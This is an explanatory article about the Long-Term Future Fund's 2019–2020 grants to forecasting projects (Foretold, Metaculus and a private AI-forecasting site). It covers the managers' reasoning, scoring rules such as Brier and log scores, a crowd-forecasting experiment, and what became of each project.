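# Long-Term Future Fund grants for forecasting and epistemics infrastructure, 2019–2020

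## The fund, its forecasting grants and the case its managers made

The Long-Term Future Fund is a pool of donations that makes mostly small grants aimed at improving the long-term future. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many of them are longtermists, who regard improving the long-term future as a key moral priority of our time. Their main worry is existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In 2019 and 2020 the fund operated through the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement. A small committee recommended grants, which the Centre checked and paid.

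A large part of that money went to AI safety research. Some went to epistemics infrastructure, meaning tools and institutions that help groups form accurate beliefs, such as note-taking software, reference works and forecasting platforms. The forecasting platforms received $232,000 over the two years, after a first $20,000 in November 2018.

### What a forecasting platform does

People on a forecasting platform enter probabilities for future events, and the site combines their answers and later scores them. A common score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who said 80% gets 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers 50% to everything averages 0.25.

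A good average score depends partly on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the events that a well-calibrated person puts at 70% come true. But it is easy to be calibrated without being useful. In a city where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who said 30% every morning would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. To score well, a forecaster also has to give probabilities closer to 100% for events that happen and closer to 0% for events that don't. A superforecaster is someone whose forecasts have proved unusually accurate over many scored questions.

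Prediction markets serve a similar purpose using prices. People trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price is a rough estimate of the event's probability.

### Who ran the fund and how they chose

In late 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism gave the fund a new management team. Matt Fallshaw, founder of the software firm Trike Apps, chaired it, and the other managers were Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. Nick Beckstead and Jonas Vollmer were advisers. The Centre hoped that a team would reach more applicants through its members' separate networks, spend more time on each decision and publish fuller explanations. It expected the managers to favour research on existential risks, especially work to make advanced AI systems robust and beneficial. Wage replaced Fallshaw as chair in mid-2019, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes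 to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019).

The team's first round was small and hurried. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) payout report (a public account of the round's grants and the managers' reasons for them) lists $95,500 in grants. The next round had been open for about a month when the fund received an unexpected donation of about $715,000, and the managers reopened applications for another two weeks. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) payout report records that they paid out $875,150, about nine times the November total. If they spent the whole donation in that round, only about $160,000 of the payout came from other money, which was less than the total for the three forecasting grants they made.

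The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) gave a higher total in a version of the same report on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. It listed 23 recommendations worth $923,150, before the Centre had finished its checks. The Centre never paid two of them, which were worth $48,000 together and had nothing to do with forecasting. One, for $20,000, did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. A private donor took on the other, for $28,000, before the Centre had decided.

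Habryka described in the comments under the forum post how the voting worked. The managers put nearly 100 applications into a spreadsheet, and each manager and adviser could score each one from −5 to +5, abstaining where they had a conflict of interest. They then held video calls to discuss every application with at least one supporter, followed up with references and applicants, and revised their scores. Almost every approved grant had at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3.

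Some managers disliked the result because the method favoured applications that everyone thought vaguely good but that excited nobody. In the second half of the month they tried another method, in which each manager proposed how to spend 15% of the budget and, separately, 45% of it. A proposal in the 15% share went through largely on that manager's judgement unless a colleague vetoed it. The managers added up the proposals in the 45% share until the money ran out. They adopted this second method, although it added only one grant to the list and dropped one.

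The manager most enthusiastic about each grant wrote the published explanation, if they had time. Habryka wrote up most of the April 2019 round, including all three forecasting grants. He tried to give the reasons that had actually persuaded him, even where another case would have been easier to defend. He also reminded one commenter that his view was only a fraction of the fund's assessment. The published case for each grant is therefore one supporter's, and the other four managers' reasons for going along with it are mostly unrecorded.

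### The platform grants

Three people received the money. Ozzie Gooen was building a forecasting tool named Foretold. Anthony Aguirre applied on behalf of Metaculus, an existing public forecasting site. Jacob Lagerros wanted to set up a private forecasting service for AI researchers. The last grant in the table comes from the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2020 payout report.

| Recipient | Purpose | Round | Amount |
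|---|---|---|---|
| Ozzie Gooen | Setting up and testing an online forecasting community | November 2018 | $20,000 |
| Ozzie Gooen | Foretold and related forecasting infrastructure | April 2019 | $70,000 |
| Anthony Aguirre | Expanding Metaculus and its community | April 2019 | $70,000 |
| Jacob Lagerros | A private forecasting service for AI researchers | April 2019 | $27,000 |
| Anthony Aguirre | Making Metaculus useful to effective altruist and other organisations | April 2020 | $65,000 |

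The three grants of April 2019 totaled $167,000, about 19% of the money paid out in that round. The fund had a stated preference for existential risk and AI, so this was a sizeable share to spend on a general-purpose tool.

### Habryka's argument

In November 2018 the managers gave their reasons in one sentence, citing Gooen's earlier work on Guesstimate (a spreadsheet in which every cell holds a probability distribution), their belief that a successful project of this kind could be very valuable, and some conversations with him. Habryka gave a fuller argument five months later in his write-up of Gooen's second grant. He had no time to set out his general views on forecasting platforms in the Metaculus write-up, so he referred readers to the Gooen one, and he described his reasons for backing Lagerros as much the same. Most of the published case for all $167,000 is therefore in one short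 list of bullet points.

Habryka wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund report that people who want to improve the long-term future do not really know what counts as progress or which specific problems need solving, though they can already see many technical and conceptual ones. To make progress, he argued, large numbers of people need a way to work on problems together and record what they have found. He thought online platforms for this were still poor, so there should be easy gains in designing better ones. That belief was also why he worked on the EA Forum and on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two related discussion sites. He was in effect recommending money for his own line of work, so he knew the field but may have been biased towards it.

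Habryka then turned to forecasting platforms in particular, which he thought had already shown promise. He wrote that recent work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock showed that a simple prediction platform can outperform major government institutions such as the CIA. He also cited older work by the economist Robin Hanson, which he said showed ways prediction markets could help with a number of interesting problems.

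His biggest concern was that nobody would use the tool. The fund's chairman, Fallshaw, had seen this happen at Trike Apps, where his team built PredictionBook, a site for recording predictions, and struggled to get people to use it. Guesstimate, which Habryka admired, had also faltered for lack of users and industry interest.

He answered that building good platforms will involve many failures, and that one should not conclude too much from a few empty sites. He pointed to the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's forecasting effort, which seemed to consistently have many people making predictions. He added that Gooen was publishing his thinking as he went, and that others could build on it even if nobody used the software.

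This is a reasonable defence of a gamble, but it is hard to see what evidence would count against it. If failures are expected on the way to success, an unused platform is no evidence that the approach is wrong, and neither is the next one. The Good Judgment Project is also a weaker counterexample than it looks. It began with government research money and gave its forecasters gift certificates for taking part, so it differs from a new site that relies on unpaid enthusiasts.

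### Did a simple platform beat the CIA?

Habryka gave no figures for the Tetlock claim, and he overstated the evidence. That evidence comes mainly from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Several research teams forecast the same geopolitical questions. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, did so much better than the other teams that IARPA dropped them after two years.

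That part of the record is strong, but the project involved more than a platform. The researchers trained people in probabilistic reasoning, put them into teams and moved the best performers into elite groups. They then combined the answers with an algorithm that gave more weight to forecasters with good records and pushed the pooled probability towards 0 or 100%. If the accuracy came from these methods, a website that only collected probabilities would not reproduce it.

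The comparison with intelligence analysts is shakier. David Ignatius reported in a 2013 *Washington Post* column that the best forecasters did about 30% better than analysts who could read secret material, and the figure is often repeated. Goldstein and colleagues later did a more careful comparison and found that the project's pooled forecasts were more accurate than a prediction market on which US intelligence analysts traded. In a 2022 review of this literature, however, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin attributed part of that gap to the pooling method, because a prediction market made up of the project's own forecasters did only about as well as the analysts' market. The analysts' market was also internal and thinly traded, and its prices were not equivalent to the CIA's considered judgement.

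It is still impressive that a well-organised crowd of amateurs, aided by good statistics, could match or beat professionals on questions about world politics. This supports Habryka's view that forecasting is tractable. It is weaker evidence for forecasting the long-term future, because most of the tournament's questions closed within about a year, and nobody can yet score a forecast about the end of the century. Hanson's work is a different kind of evidence because, by Habryka's own description, it concerns what prediction markets could do.

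The argument also has a gap. Habryka begins with people who do not know which problems need solving, but a forecasting platform works on questions that somebody has already made precise enough to score. In Tetlock's tournament, the organisers supplied the questions. One could reply that writing a scorable question resolves confusion by forcing people to say what they mean. That seems plausible to me, but the write-up does not include this argument, and the tournament did not test it.

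(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "That is plausible, but Habryka did not make the point, and the tournament did not test it.")

### How much of this concerns AI

Habryka did not mention risks from AI in his case for Gooen's grant. The forecasting site would help make the future safer by improving decisions in general, and he did not try to estimate how much difference better decisions would make.

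The applicants stated different aims. Lagerros, the most direct, wanted AI safety and policy researchers to have access to forecasters as good as superforecasters. Gooen wrote that the main aim was to help effective altruists set better priorities. One of his sample questions from 2018 was how many Google searches there would be in 2020 for "reinforcement learning", a method of training AI. Aguirre's stated aims were to give science, technology and effective altruist communities well-calibrated predictions and to encourage a wider culture of accountable forecasting.

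Habryka hoped to write a fuller post on forecasting platforms later. He had probably not done so by April 2020, when he justified the second Metaculus grant by linking to his earlier grant write-up. In the April 2020 report, he also said he was cutting back his time on the fund and gave himself only about a 40% chance of producing longer write-ups for that round or the next. It is unclear whether the fuller post on forecasting platforms ever appeared.

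### Objections from the comment thread

The forum post received more than 180 comments, and several were about the platforms. One commenter asked why the fund was giving money to small companies instead of investing in them. Another answered that only Metaculus was a company and that the legal work of setting up investments was probably not worth it for one case a year.

Someone asked a similar question about Gooen's project, which they thought many companies would pay for. Habryka replied that he did not want Gooen to commit so early to running a business, since the technology might work best on a non-profit basis. He also did not know whether a charity could legally hold such a stake.

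Gooen joined in, explaining that he had hoped to make Guesstimate a company that would also serve effective altruists, but had found that the realistic ways of selling it led to specialised products, such as a real estate tool, that were of little use to them. The commenter suggested building such products anyway and keeping the research in a separate arm, as the telephone business once did with Bell Labs. Gooen replied that he was planning over roughly 10 to 30 years, and that building a business first could take 6 to 20 of them. Asked whether that horizon came from his expectations about artificial general intelligence, he more or less agreed. Gooen makes a persuasive case that drifting towards paying customers is dangerous, but paying customers are also a test of whether anyone wants a product, and Habryka feared low use.

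Another objection was that the grant might duplicate work at Ought, a non-profit the fund was also supporting, whose Mosaic software seemed to address a similar problem. Habryka expected the two to coordinate and pointed out that Gooen had been the main developer of Mosaic's first version. Gooen explained that Mosaic broke large problems into tiny pieces of text, while his own tool had people assign probabilities to future events and share their information separately.

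Commenters also worried that applicants needed to know the managers. Habryka answered in the Long-Term Future Fund thread that he had never dealt directly with about six of the people whose grants he wrote up, but that referrals from people he trusted mattered a good deal. Checking a stranger properly could take an extra five to ten hours. Among the forecasting grantees, he knew Gooen in person, had followed Lagerros's work in the community, and did not know Aguirre well.

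One reader of the whole thread listed four grants, worth $138,000, that had drawn repeated and unresolved doubts. Metaculus was among them, because it might overlap with the other forecasting projects and an investment might have suited it better. The reader also highlighted a suggestion that the fund follow up with recipients and publish what it learned. Habryka had told another commenter that he would like to do this, but that the managers lacked the time. He planned to examine past grants when recipients reapplied, which he expected many to do, but this would leave out projects whose recipients did not reapply.

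## Foretold: Ozzie Gooen's forecasting tool

Ozzie Gooen built Guesstimate, his spreadsheet of probability distributions, in 2016. Two years later he joined the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, and began to study forecasting. The plan he took to the fund in late 2018 was mainly for a community of effective altruist forecasters, researchers and data scientists who would predict quantities that mattered to the movement. Organisations would use the predictions to set priorities. One sample question in the Long-Term Future Fund report was how many "plan changes" the careers charity 80,000 Hours would cause in 2020, meaning how many people would change their career plans because of its advice.

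By the spring of 2019, the software had become the main expense. Gooen had a working prototype, Foretold, and wanted $70,000 to hire an engineer. He wrote in his application that engineers were expensive and that a guaranteed budget would give potential hires some security. Members of several organisations had told him that no existing system suited them and that they would use Foretold once it had certain features. This was encouraging, though they might not have used it even after those features were added.

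### What Foretold did

Gooen opened Foretold to the effective altruism and LessWrong communities in October 2019, with a post titled *Introducing Foretold.io* (2019). Foretold accepted distribution forecasts of any shape, while most forecasting tools of the time took yes-or-no questions or offered a narrow choice of curves. A distribution forecast spreads probability over the possible values of a quantity instead of giving one number. Users typed a range such as "5 to 20", as they did in Guesstimate, or combined several curves into one with two peaks, which is useful when a quantity depends on some event. For example, a charity might expect to raise about $1 million if its main donor renews and about $300,000 if not. A single bell curve centred between those amounts would put most of its weight on totals that nobody expects.

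The editor was harder to build than Gooen had hoped. He wanted to reuse the one from Guesstimate, which drew random samples and displayed them as a histogram. But scoring a forecast requires the height of the curve at the exact value that came true, and random samples give a slightly different height each time, so forecasters would have gained or lost points by luck. Gooen recalled in QURI's *Squiggle: Technical Overview* (2020) that he tried to smooth the samples but couldn't get it to work well. He and his helpers then wrote an editor that calculated simple combinations of curves directly. Foretold used the old editor for anything more complicated, so users had to keep track of two slightly different notations.

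Groups could set up private "communities" with their own questions. Several effective altruist organisations were already making internal forecasts, almost all in Google Docs, and Gooen thought the lack of easy private groups was one of the main reasons they stayed there. Programmers could also write bots that entered forecasts and received their own scores.

In the discussion under *Introducing Foretold.io*, Gooen described Metaculus as a single optimised process for one large list of questions, and said he had made Foretold for trying out different forecasting methods. He admitted that a site divided into communities is poor at steering people towards a central set of valuable questions. The division probably also made low use, the fund's biggest worry, harder to overcome, because it spread a small number of forecasters across separate groups.

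Gooen wanted Foretold to handle 1,000 or more live questions at a time, which he expected to require new ideas in both the interface and the software behind it. A related project, Ken, was meant to let organisations keep structured data in what were effectively private versions of Wikidata, a public database of machine-readable facts. Ken could have helped Foretold handle more questions, because a table of 20 charities and 50 measures makes 1,000 questions without anyone having to write each one. Foretold did acquire tables of forecasts, and Gooen began connecting Ken's code to it, but by November 2020 he wrote that he had been using Ken only "a little" there.

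Gooen's short-term measures of success were user activity, upvotes on LessWrong and feedback from effective altruist researchers. These measures are weak, since upvotes show only that readers liked a post about the tool, and a site can be busy without improving anyone's decisions. In the longer term he hoped to set up procedures for evaluating many projects, including his own. He gave no user numbers at the launch but listed some uses: personal questions, internal predictions at the Future of Humanity Institute, a few small experiments and a tournament on the results of the upcoming survey of effective altruists. By then he had spent about $25,000 of the fund's $90,000, mostly on contractors for programming and design.

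### Scoring a distribution forecast

The Brier score works for yes-or-no questions. Forecasts of a quantity are often scored with the log score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives it as the natural logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the value that came true. Higher scores are better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes the log score as strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the distribution they believe.

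For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log score when the answer is x is

−ln(σ√(2π)) − (x − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term falls as the curve gets wider, because a wide curve is low everywhere. The second term penalizes misses, and it grows with the number of standard deviations between the mean and the answer. To use invented numbers, suppose two people forecast a quantity that turns out to be 120.

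| Forecaster | Mean | Standard deviation | Width term | Penalty for missing | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | −3.22 | −2.00 | −5.22 |
| B | 100 | 30 | −4.32 | −0.22 | −4.54 |

A and B both had a best guess of 100, which was 20 too low, but B scores better because A was too sure. If the answer had been within about 16 of 100, A would have scored better.

Foretold's rule differed slightly from this one. *Foretold scoring* (Lagerros, 2019), published that October, derives it. The team behind the main experiment on the site described their measure as a version of the logarithmic rule, but they treated 0 as a perfect score, whereas the logarithm of a curve's height has no upper limit.

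### Predicting one researcher's conclusions

That experiment was the most substantial work done on Foretold. Jacob Lagerros, Gooen and several colleagues ran it in 2019 and described it in *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* and a more detailed second part. They thought the movement had too few people who could judge claims across many fields, a skill it needed to choose grants and research priorities. They wanted to test whether a crowd could substitute for one such person.

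For questions too vague to score directly, the team named a trusted judge and had forecasters predict what the judge would conclude.

The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher who tests books by investigating a sample of their claims. She picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that pre-industrial Britain's legal climate was more favourable to industrialisation than continental Europe's. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first estimate, usually as a distribution over the probability she expected to assign the claim after ten more hours of research.

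Nineteen forecasters then predicted what she would say about each claim after researching it for about 45 minutes, and explained their reasoning in comments. The team had recruited them through a mailing list of people from effective altruist events and other forecasting sites. Each received a base sum plus a payment that depended on how far they beat the crowd's combined forecast. They didn't know which claims Van Nostrand would investigate, so they had reason to work on all of them.

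She spent six hours on eight of the ten claims, which the team had picked at random. Before she started, she could read the sources and arguments from the comments, but not the forecasters' probabilities or opinions. She saw those only after reaching her conclusions, and she changed none of her conclusions as a result. To test her consistency, she later put three more hours into each of two claims and reassessed the others from her notes after a week. The team judged her highly consistent.

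*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, Part 2, reports that a simple average of the 19 people's forecasts scored about −0.5, which the team compared to giving 70% to a yes-or-no event that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored around −4, roughly like giving 5% to something that happens. These comparisons fit base-2 logarithms, so the scores are on a different scale from those of A and B. The team later added a second group of paid online workers, who also scored around −4, but they had put in less effort and nobody had told them whose judgement they were predicting.

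The gap is large, but it is based on eight claims from one book, evaluated by one judge. The 95% confidence intervals for the two groups of forecasters overlapped for most of the experiment. Van Nostrand was also briefed on the forecasters' comments, so the forecasters may have influenced the conclusions they were trying to predict. The experiment measured agreement with her, and how useful that is depends on how good her judgement is.

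Her three-minute estimates were also easy to beat. The team suspected that much of the improvement came from averaging several people's distributions, which makes the result wider. A crowd that knows no more than the judge can outscore her quick guess by being less certain, as B outscored A. Most of the gain came from the first two forecasts on each question, which fits that explanation. But the person who forecast first on most questions was also one of the best, and later forecasters could see the running average and may have stayed close to it.

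The team estimated costs from a survey of the participants, leaving out its own time. A forecast from the crowd cost about 20% more per question than asking Van Nostrand directly. The team valued information by how much it reduced uncertainty, with more weight on important questions, and found that a dollar spent on the crowd bought about 72% as much value as a dollar spent on her. Together, these figures imply that the crowd supplied about 86% of the value of her research. The online workers' forecasts had negative value because they were on average further from her conclusions than her own first guesses were.

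The team had not set out to show that the method was cheap, but argued that it could still be useful when a researcher has 100 claims to check and time for ten. They noted that the rewards would have to grow in proportion, so a larger version would save the researcher's time but not money. A smaller crowd looks more likely to save money. If two or three people can do most of the work, there is little reason to pay 19, provided the organisers can identify those people in advance.

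They also worried that the judgements easiest to hand to a crowd might be the least important ones. In their example, a crowd predicting a venture capitalist's decisions could say "no investment" every time, be right in 99 cases out of 100, and miss the one investment that mattered. The same problem applies to grantmaking, one of the uses they had in mind.

The Long-Term Future Fund and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on existential risk, paid for the experiment. According to a footnote in Part 2, the organisers doubled the forecasters' payments after seeing the results because the original scheme had been too harsh.

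### From Foretold to Squiggle

Gooen did not say exactly when he stopped developing Foretold, but his records suggest it was in 2020. The last Foretold items among his public programming notebooks date from April of that year, and he made one of them for Ought, a non-profit. In November, he wrote in QURI's *Squiggle Overview (2020)* that he was splitting his time between Squiggle, writing and running an organisation. He still hoped that people would one day submit complex predictions to Foretold.

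Squiggle is a small programming language for writing probability distributions, and it grew out of the editor that had caused so much trouble in Foretold. Gooen estimated that about 90% of the work on it up to then had gone into that editor. In Squiggle, "5 to 10" gives a skewed curve with a 5% chance of a value below 5 and a 5% chance of one above 10. Users can also write functions that return a distribution. In principle, a user could submit a single function that forecasts any company's value on any date until 2050, instead of forecasting one company's value on one date as in Foretold.

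Gooen gave no explicit reason for setting Foretold aside in either the 2020 posts or his later account. He probably did so because he had come to find functions more promising. Functions could also have provided another way to handle thousands of questions. He was Squiggle's only active developer in 2020, and he estimated that ambitious versions would take anywhere from 50 to more than 5,000 engineer-years.

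Gooen was running the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a non-profit he had started in 2019. According to QURI's timeline, it was meant to support his projects and those of Parallel Forecast, a venture by Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber. Gooen left the Future of Humanity Institute in 2020 to work at QURI full-time. By June 2022, QURI had received over $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the Future Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* page. The $90,000 for Foretold was a smaller sum and came earlier.

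QURI released an early version of Squiggle in 2022 and took over Guesstimate in 2023. In December 2025 Gooen launched RoastMyPost, which uses language models to evaluate blog posts. By then he was doing most of the institute's work himself.

Gooen ended new development at QURI in June 2026. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen (2026) wrote that he was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. He felt constrained by his computing budget and had become more concerned that advanced AI might arrive soon. Foretold had not worked "for some time", and he would now formally close it. Guesstimate, Squiggle's website and RoastMyPost would stay online, with enough money for at least four years of basic upkeep. He said researchers still used Guesstimate and Squiggle, but he was unsure whether Squiggle offered enough to attract a large company, especially now that language models had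 become so capable. QURI had been active for about seven years, short of the 10 to 30 he had planned for in 2019.

### Sempere's review of the fund's grants

Gooen hoped to have many projects evaluated, including his own, but this happened only in part. At his suggestion, Nuño Sempere (2021) reviewed the grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. Sempere had joined QURI the year before. He searched briefly for each recipient on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, contacted few people, and compared what he found with what one might have expected from the grant.

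| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did as well as expected or better, or 65% of the 17 that Sempere could judge. The difference matters because the six unclear grants received more than a third of the money. He first took a lack of online results as a sign of failure, but when he followed up, he found that some recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He put the overall success rate at 30 to 40% and found it intuitively disappointing, though he thought it might be about right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few large successes. Recipients who had already done similar work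 seemed to do much better, which would have favoured Gooen, who had already built Guesstimate.

Sempere shared his verdicts on individual grants with some of the fund's managers but kept most of them private, partly because a mistaken verdict could hurt the person concerned. He published two as examples, on a maker of AI safety videos and a community centre in Moscow. He left five other grants, worth $195,000, out of his totals because of conflicts of interest, and did not name them. Gooen's two grants were probably among the five, since he and Sempere worked together. Even if Sempere did assess them, his published figures don't show how well Foretold did.

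## Metaculus and a private forecasting service for AI researchers

Unlike Foretold, Metaculus already had an audience when it applied to the fund. It opened in 2016, and by early 2019 it had about 10,000 registered users, over 120,000 predictions and more than 1,000 questions, according to the physicist Anthony Aguirre, one of its founders. That averages about 120 predictions per question and 12 per user. Because keen forecasters update their answers often, most registered users had probably made very few predictions. Aguirre asked for $150,000 to expand the site in two ways.

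### The features Aguirre planned

He wanted to make Metaculus more sociable by adding private messages, notifications and private groups. Users would also be able to follow one another's predictions and so form small teams around a question. He also planned to reward users for sharing information, which they otherwise have some reason to keep to themselves in a scored competition.

Aguirre's more ambitious plan was to link questions into a network. In the simplest case, a user would ask for an alert about one question whenever the probability on another moved sharply. A stronger link would record a logical relation, for example that Y can happen only if X does. His ultimate goal was a crowd-built model that would carry new information from each question to those linked to it.

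Suppose X is that a company finishes a new chip this year, and Y is that it sells one this year. It can't sell a chip it hasn't finished, so the probability of Y is the probability of X multiplied by the probability of a sale if the chip is finished. If forecasters put X at 40% and a sale of a finished chip at 50%, Y should be at 20%. If news from a supplier then raises X to 80%, the network could move Y to 40% before anyone looks at that question again.

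Forecasters can also reason in the other direction. If the year ends with no sale and no other news, the probability of X should fall from its original 40% to 25%, because there was an 80% chance of no sale, and in a quarter of those cases the company had finished the chip.

The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to estimate the 50% chance of Y given X, and news about X may change that probability. A chip finished in January is more likely to sell that year than one finished in December, so a report that work is ahead of schedule should raise the probability of Y by more than the automatic update would. Also, 1,000 questions form almost 500,000 pairs, and the questions in most pairs are unrelated.

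Metaculus built parts of the first plan. Users can now follow a question, and Metaculus sells organisations private copies of the platform for collecting their own staff's forecasts. It also added paired questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens and if it doesn't. Each pair gives the probabilities for a single link, but Metaculus does not seem to have built the self-updating network. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, still listed conditional forecasts among the open challenges for AI forecasters.

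### Why the fund paid less than half, and then came back

The fund gave Metaculus $70,000. Habryka thought Metaculus had provided a valuable service and that its team was unusually helpful to organisations working on existential risk. But nobody worked on it full time. He wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund report that projects like this go much better with one core champion, and that Aguirre did not seem able to fill that role. Habryka hoped Metaculus would use the money to hire someone who could, ideally a programmer or interface designer, though he left the choice to the team. He said he had not investigated the project thoroughly.

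He also worried about competition from the Good Judgment Project, which had far more money and people, though he had cited the same project as a reason for hope about user numbers. Both points can be true, but together they suggest that there were only so many willing forecasters and that a better-known site already had many of them.

Habryka could imagine recommending the full amount if Metaculus found a competent champion. This condition limited the fund's possible loss, but it may have made hiring harder, because a good candidate would want assurance of more than about a year's salary. It also changed the grant's purpose, since Aguirre had asked for money to build features and Habryka mainly wanted to pay for a person.

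In April 2020 the fund gave another $65,000 to make Metaculus useful and available to effective altruist and other organisations. The two grants together totalled $15,000 less than Aguirre's first request. As far as Habryka knew, Metaculus now had its full-time champion, Tamay Besiroglu. Habryka had also used the site more and come to prefer it to the Good Judgment Project. He liked entering distribution forecasts, and he thought the people who chose Metaculus's questions were much better at producing forecasts that mattered to him and, he guessed, to others working on global catastrophic risk.

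He did not say that either strength was new, so part of what had changed was how well he knew the site. He also did not compare the two platforms' accuracy. The April 2020 Long-Term Future Fund report bases its case for the second grant largely on one satisfied user's experience. That experience is relevant when the aim is to make a site useful to people like him, but it doesn't show whether anyone acted differently because of the site.

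### Lagerros and the private site

Lagerros planned to have some of the forecasting on his private platform done by aspiring effective altruists who were very well calibrated and whose time was less scarce than that of the AI researchers they served.

He already had a half-time salary from EA Grants, another programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and money for project expenses from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. He had left a master's degree to work on the project full time, but logistical problems with other grantmakers then left him short of money. The fund's $27,000 was for food, housing, travel and some financial security over about 12 months.

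Habryka did not assess the application in detail. The Berkeley initiative and the Future of Humanity Institute had already looked into the project more closely, and he was happy to fill the gap. He knew some of Lagerros's essays and thought he had competently co-directed a 2016 conference. This seems reasonable for a small grant made for a practical reason, but the fund did not publish the other funders' assessments, so its donors could not check the reasoning. The support was also partly circular, because Habryka counted the collaboration between Lagerros and Metaculus in favour of both.

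That help was Metaculus AI, a private, AI-focused version of the site that Lagerros set up with Ben Goldhaber. It appears to have been running before the fund paid anything. *Inviting EA forecasters to AI forecasting platform* (Lagerros, 2019) announced on 30 January 2019 that a platform was live and that its users included superforecasters and researchers from OpenAI and UC Berkeley. Lagerros offered regular prizes of $400 and $200 for the best comments and ran online workshops.

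In *AI forecasting online workshop*, an invitation to a May session, Lagerros reported that about 20 people, including superforecasters, AI safety researchers and undergraduates, had tried a new format. They worked silently in a shared document, breaking a question into parts and turning their uncertainty into probabilities. He wrote that most found it effective and fun, but he gave no accuracy results.

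Much of the surviving output concerns how to write scorable questions, which Habryka's general argument for platforms did not cover. Lagerros and Goldhaber found this surprisingly hard. The answer to the seemingly clear question "Will an AI lab have been nationalised by 2024?" would technically be yes if the US government took over General Motors to save its car business, because the company also had a self-driving research division. Another question was when software would play Angry Birds better than any human. Few researchers were working on this, so the answer depended more on whether anyone would try than on the state of AI.

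They published 76 questions about AI progress with detailed rules for deciding the answers, and recruited a council of AI researchers to judge cases that no fixed rule could settle. They also wrote standard definitions with help from users of the private site. Lagerros and Goldhaber's *Technical AI Forecasting Dictionary* made these free for any project to use and named David Manheim as the person developing them further. One definition counts a job as "automatable" once a machine can outperform the median-skilled employee at no more than 10,000 times the cost. That threshold is precise, but a job could meet it decades before any employer would want the machine, so the definition may miss what a policy researcher cares about.

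*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) probably analyzes some of the private site's forecasts. Javier Prieto wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder now called Coefficient Giving. In an appendix, he examined AI questions that Metaculus ran on a separate part of its site in late 2019 and early 2020, with a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts. He did not name Lagerros, but his description matches the private site.

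Prieto's scores compare a forecast with one that spreads its probability evenly over the question's range, which scores 0. The private group averaged 1.77 on 11 questions about quantities. Metaculus averaged 0.70 in a later public tournament on AI and 2.17 across all questions of this kind on the site. The private group may have been better than the tournament's forecasters, but it answered different questions, and only 11 of them. The scores also depend on the range the question writer chose, because an even spread over a very wide range is easy to beat.

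It is unclear when the private site closed. If these were its questions, it was active until at least early 2020. Lagerros intended it to support decisions at AI safety and policy organisations, but no organisation seems to have publicly described what it did with the forecasts.

### Metaculus since 2020

Metaculus is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal commitment to a public purpose (Metaculus 2026). It runs public tournaments, sells private copies of its platform, and hires out professional forecasters. In July 2024 it announced that it was making its code open source, according to LessWrong's *Metaculus* page. Open Philanthropy has provided most of its known philanthropic funding.

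| Date | Funder | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | Expanding the platform and community | $70,000 |
| July 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Forecasts about machine learning | $100,000 |
| April 2020 | Long-Term Future Fund | Making Metaculus useful to organisations | $65,000 |
| May 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Platform and services | $5,500,000 |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Platform | $3,000,000 |
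| April 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Platform | $2,750,000 |

A further $532,400 went to tournaments comparing language models with people, as Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments* page records.

AI has become one of the site's main subjects. One series, based on questions identified by the consultancy Arb Research, covers frontier models, safety teams at AI companies and the EU's AI Act. But a question of obvious interest to people working on AI risk may still attract few answers. *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction* (Charles, 2021) asked for the funder's total in 2025 and had 23 forecasters when it closed almost four years later.

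The public tournament that Prieto analysed is the best test of how well Metaculus forecast AI in those years. Open Philanthropy commissioned the forecasts in 2019, and 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. The combined forecasts beat an even spread of probability about 70% of the time. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers.

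But the other errors may not be much evidence about AI. Prieto pointed out that some of the questions relied on a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and that the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Lagerros and Goldhaber had warned about weak questions like these, and prize money had not prevented them.

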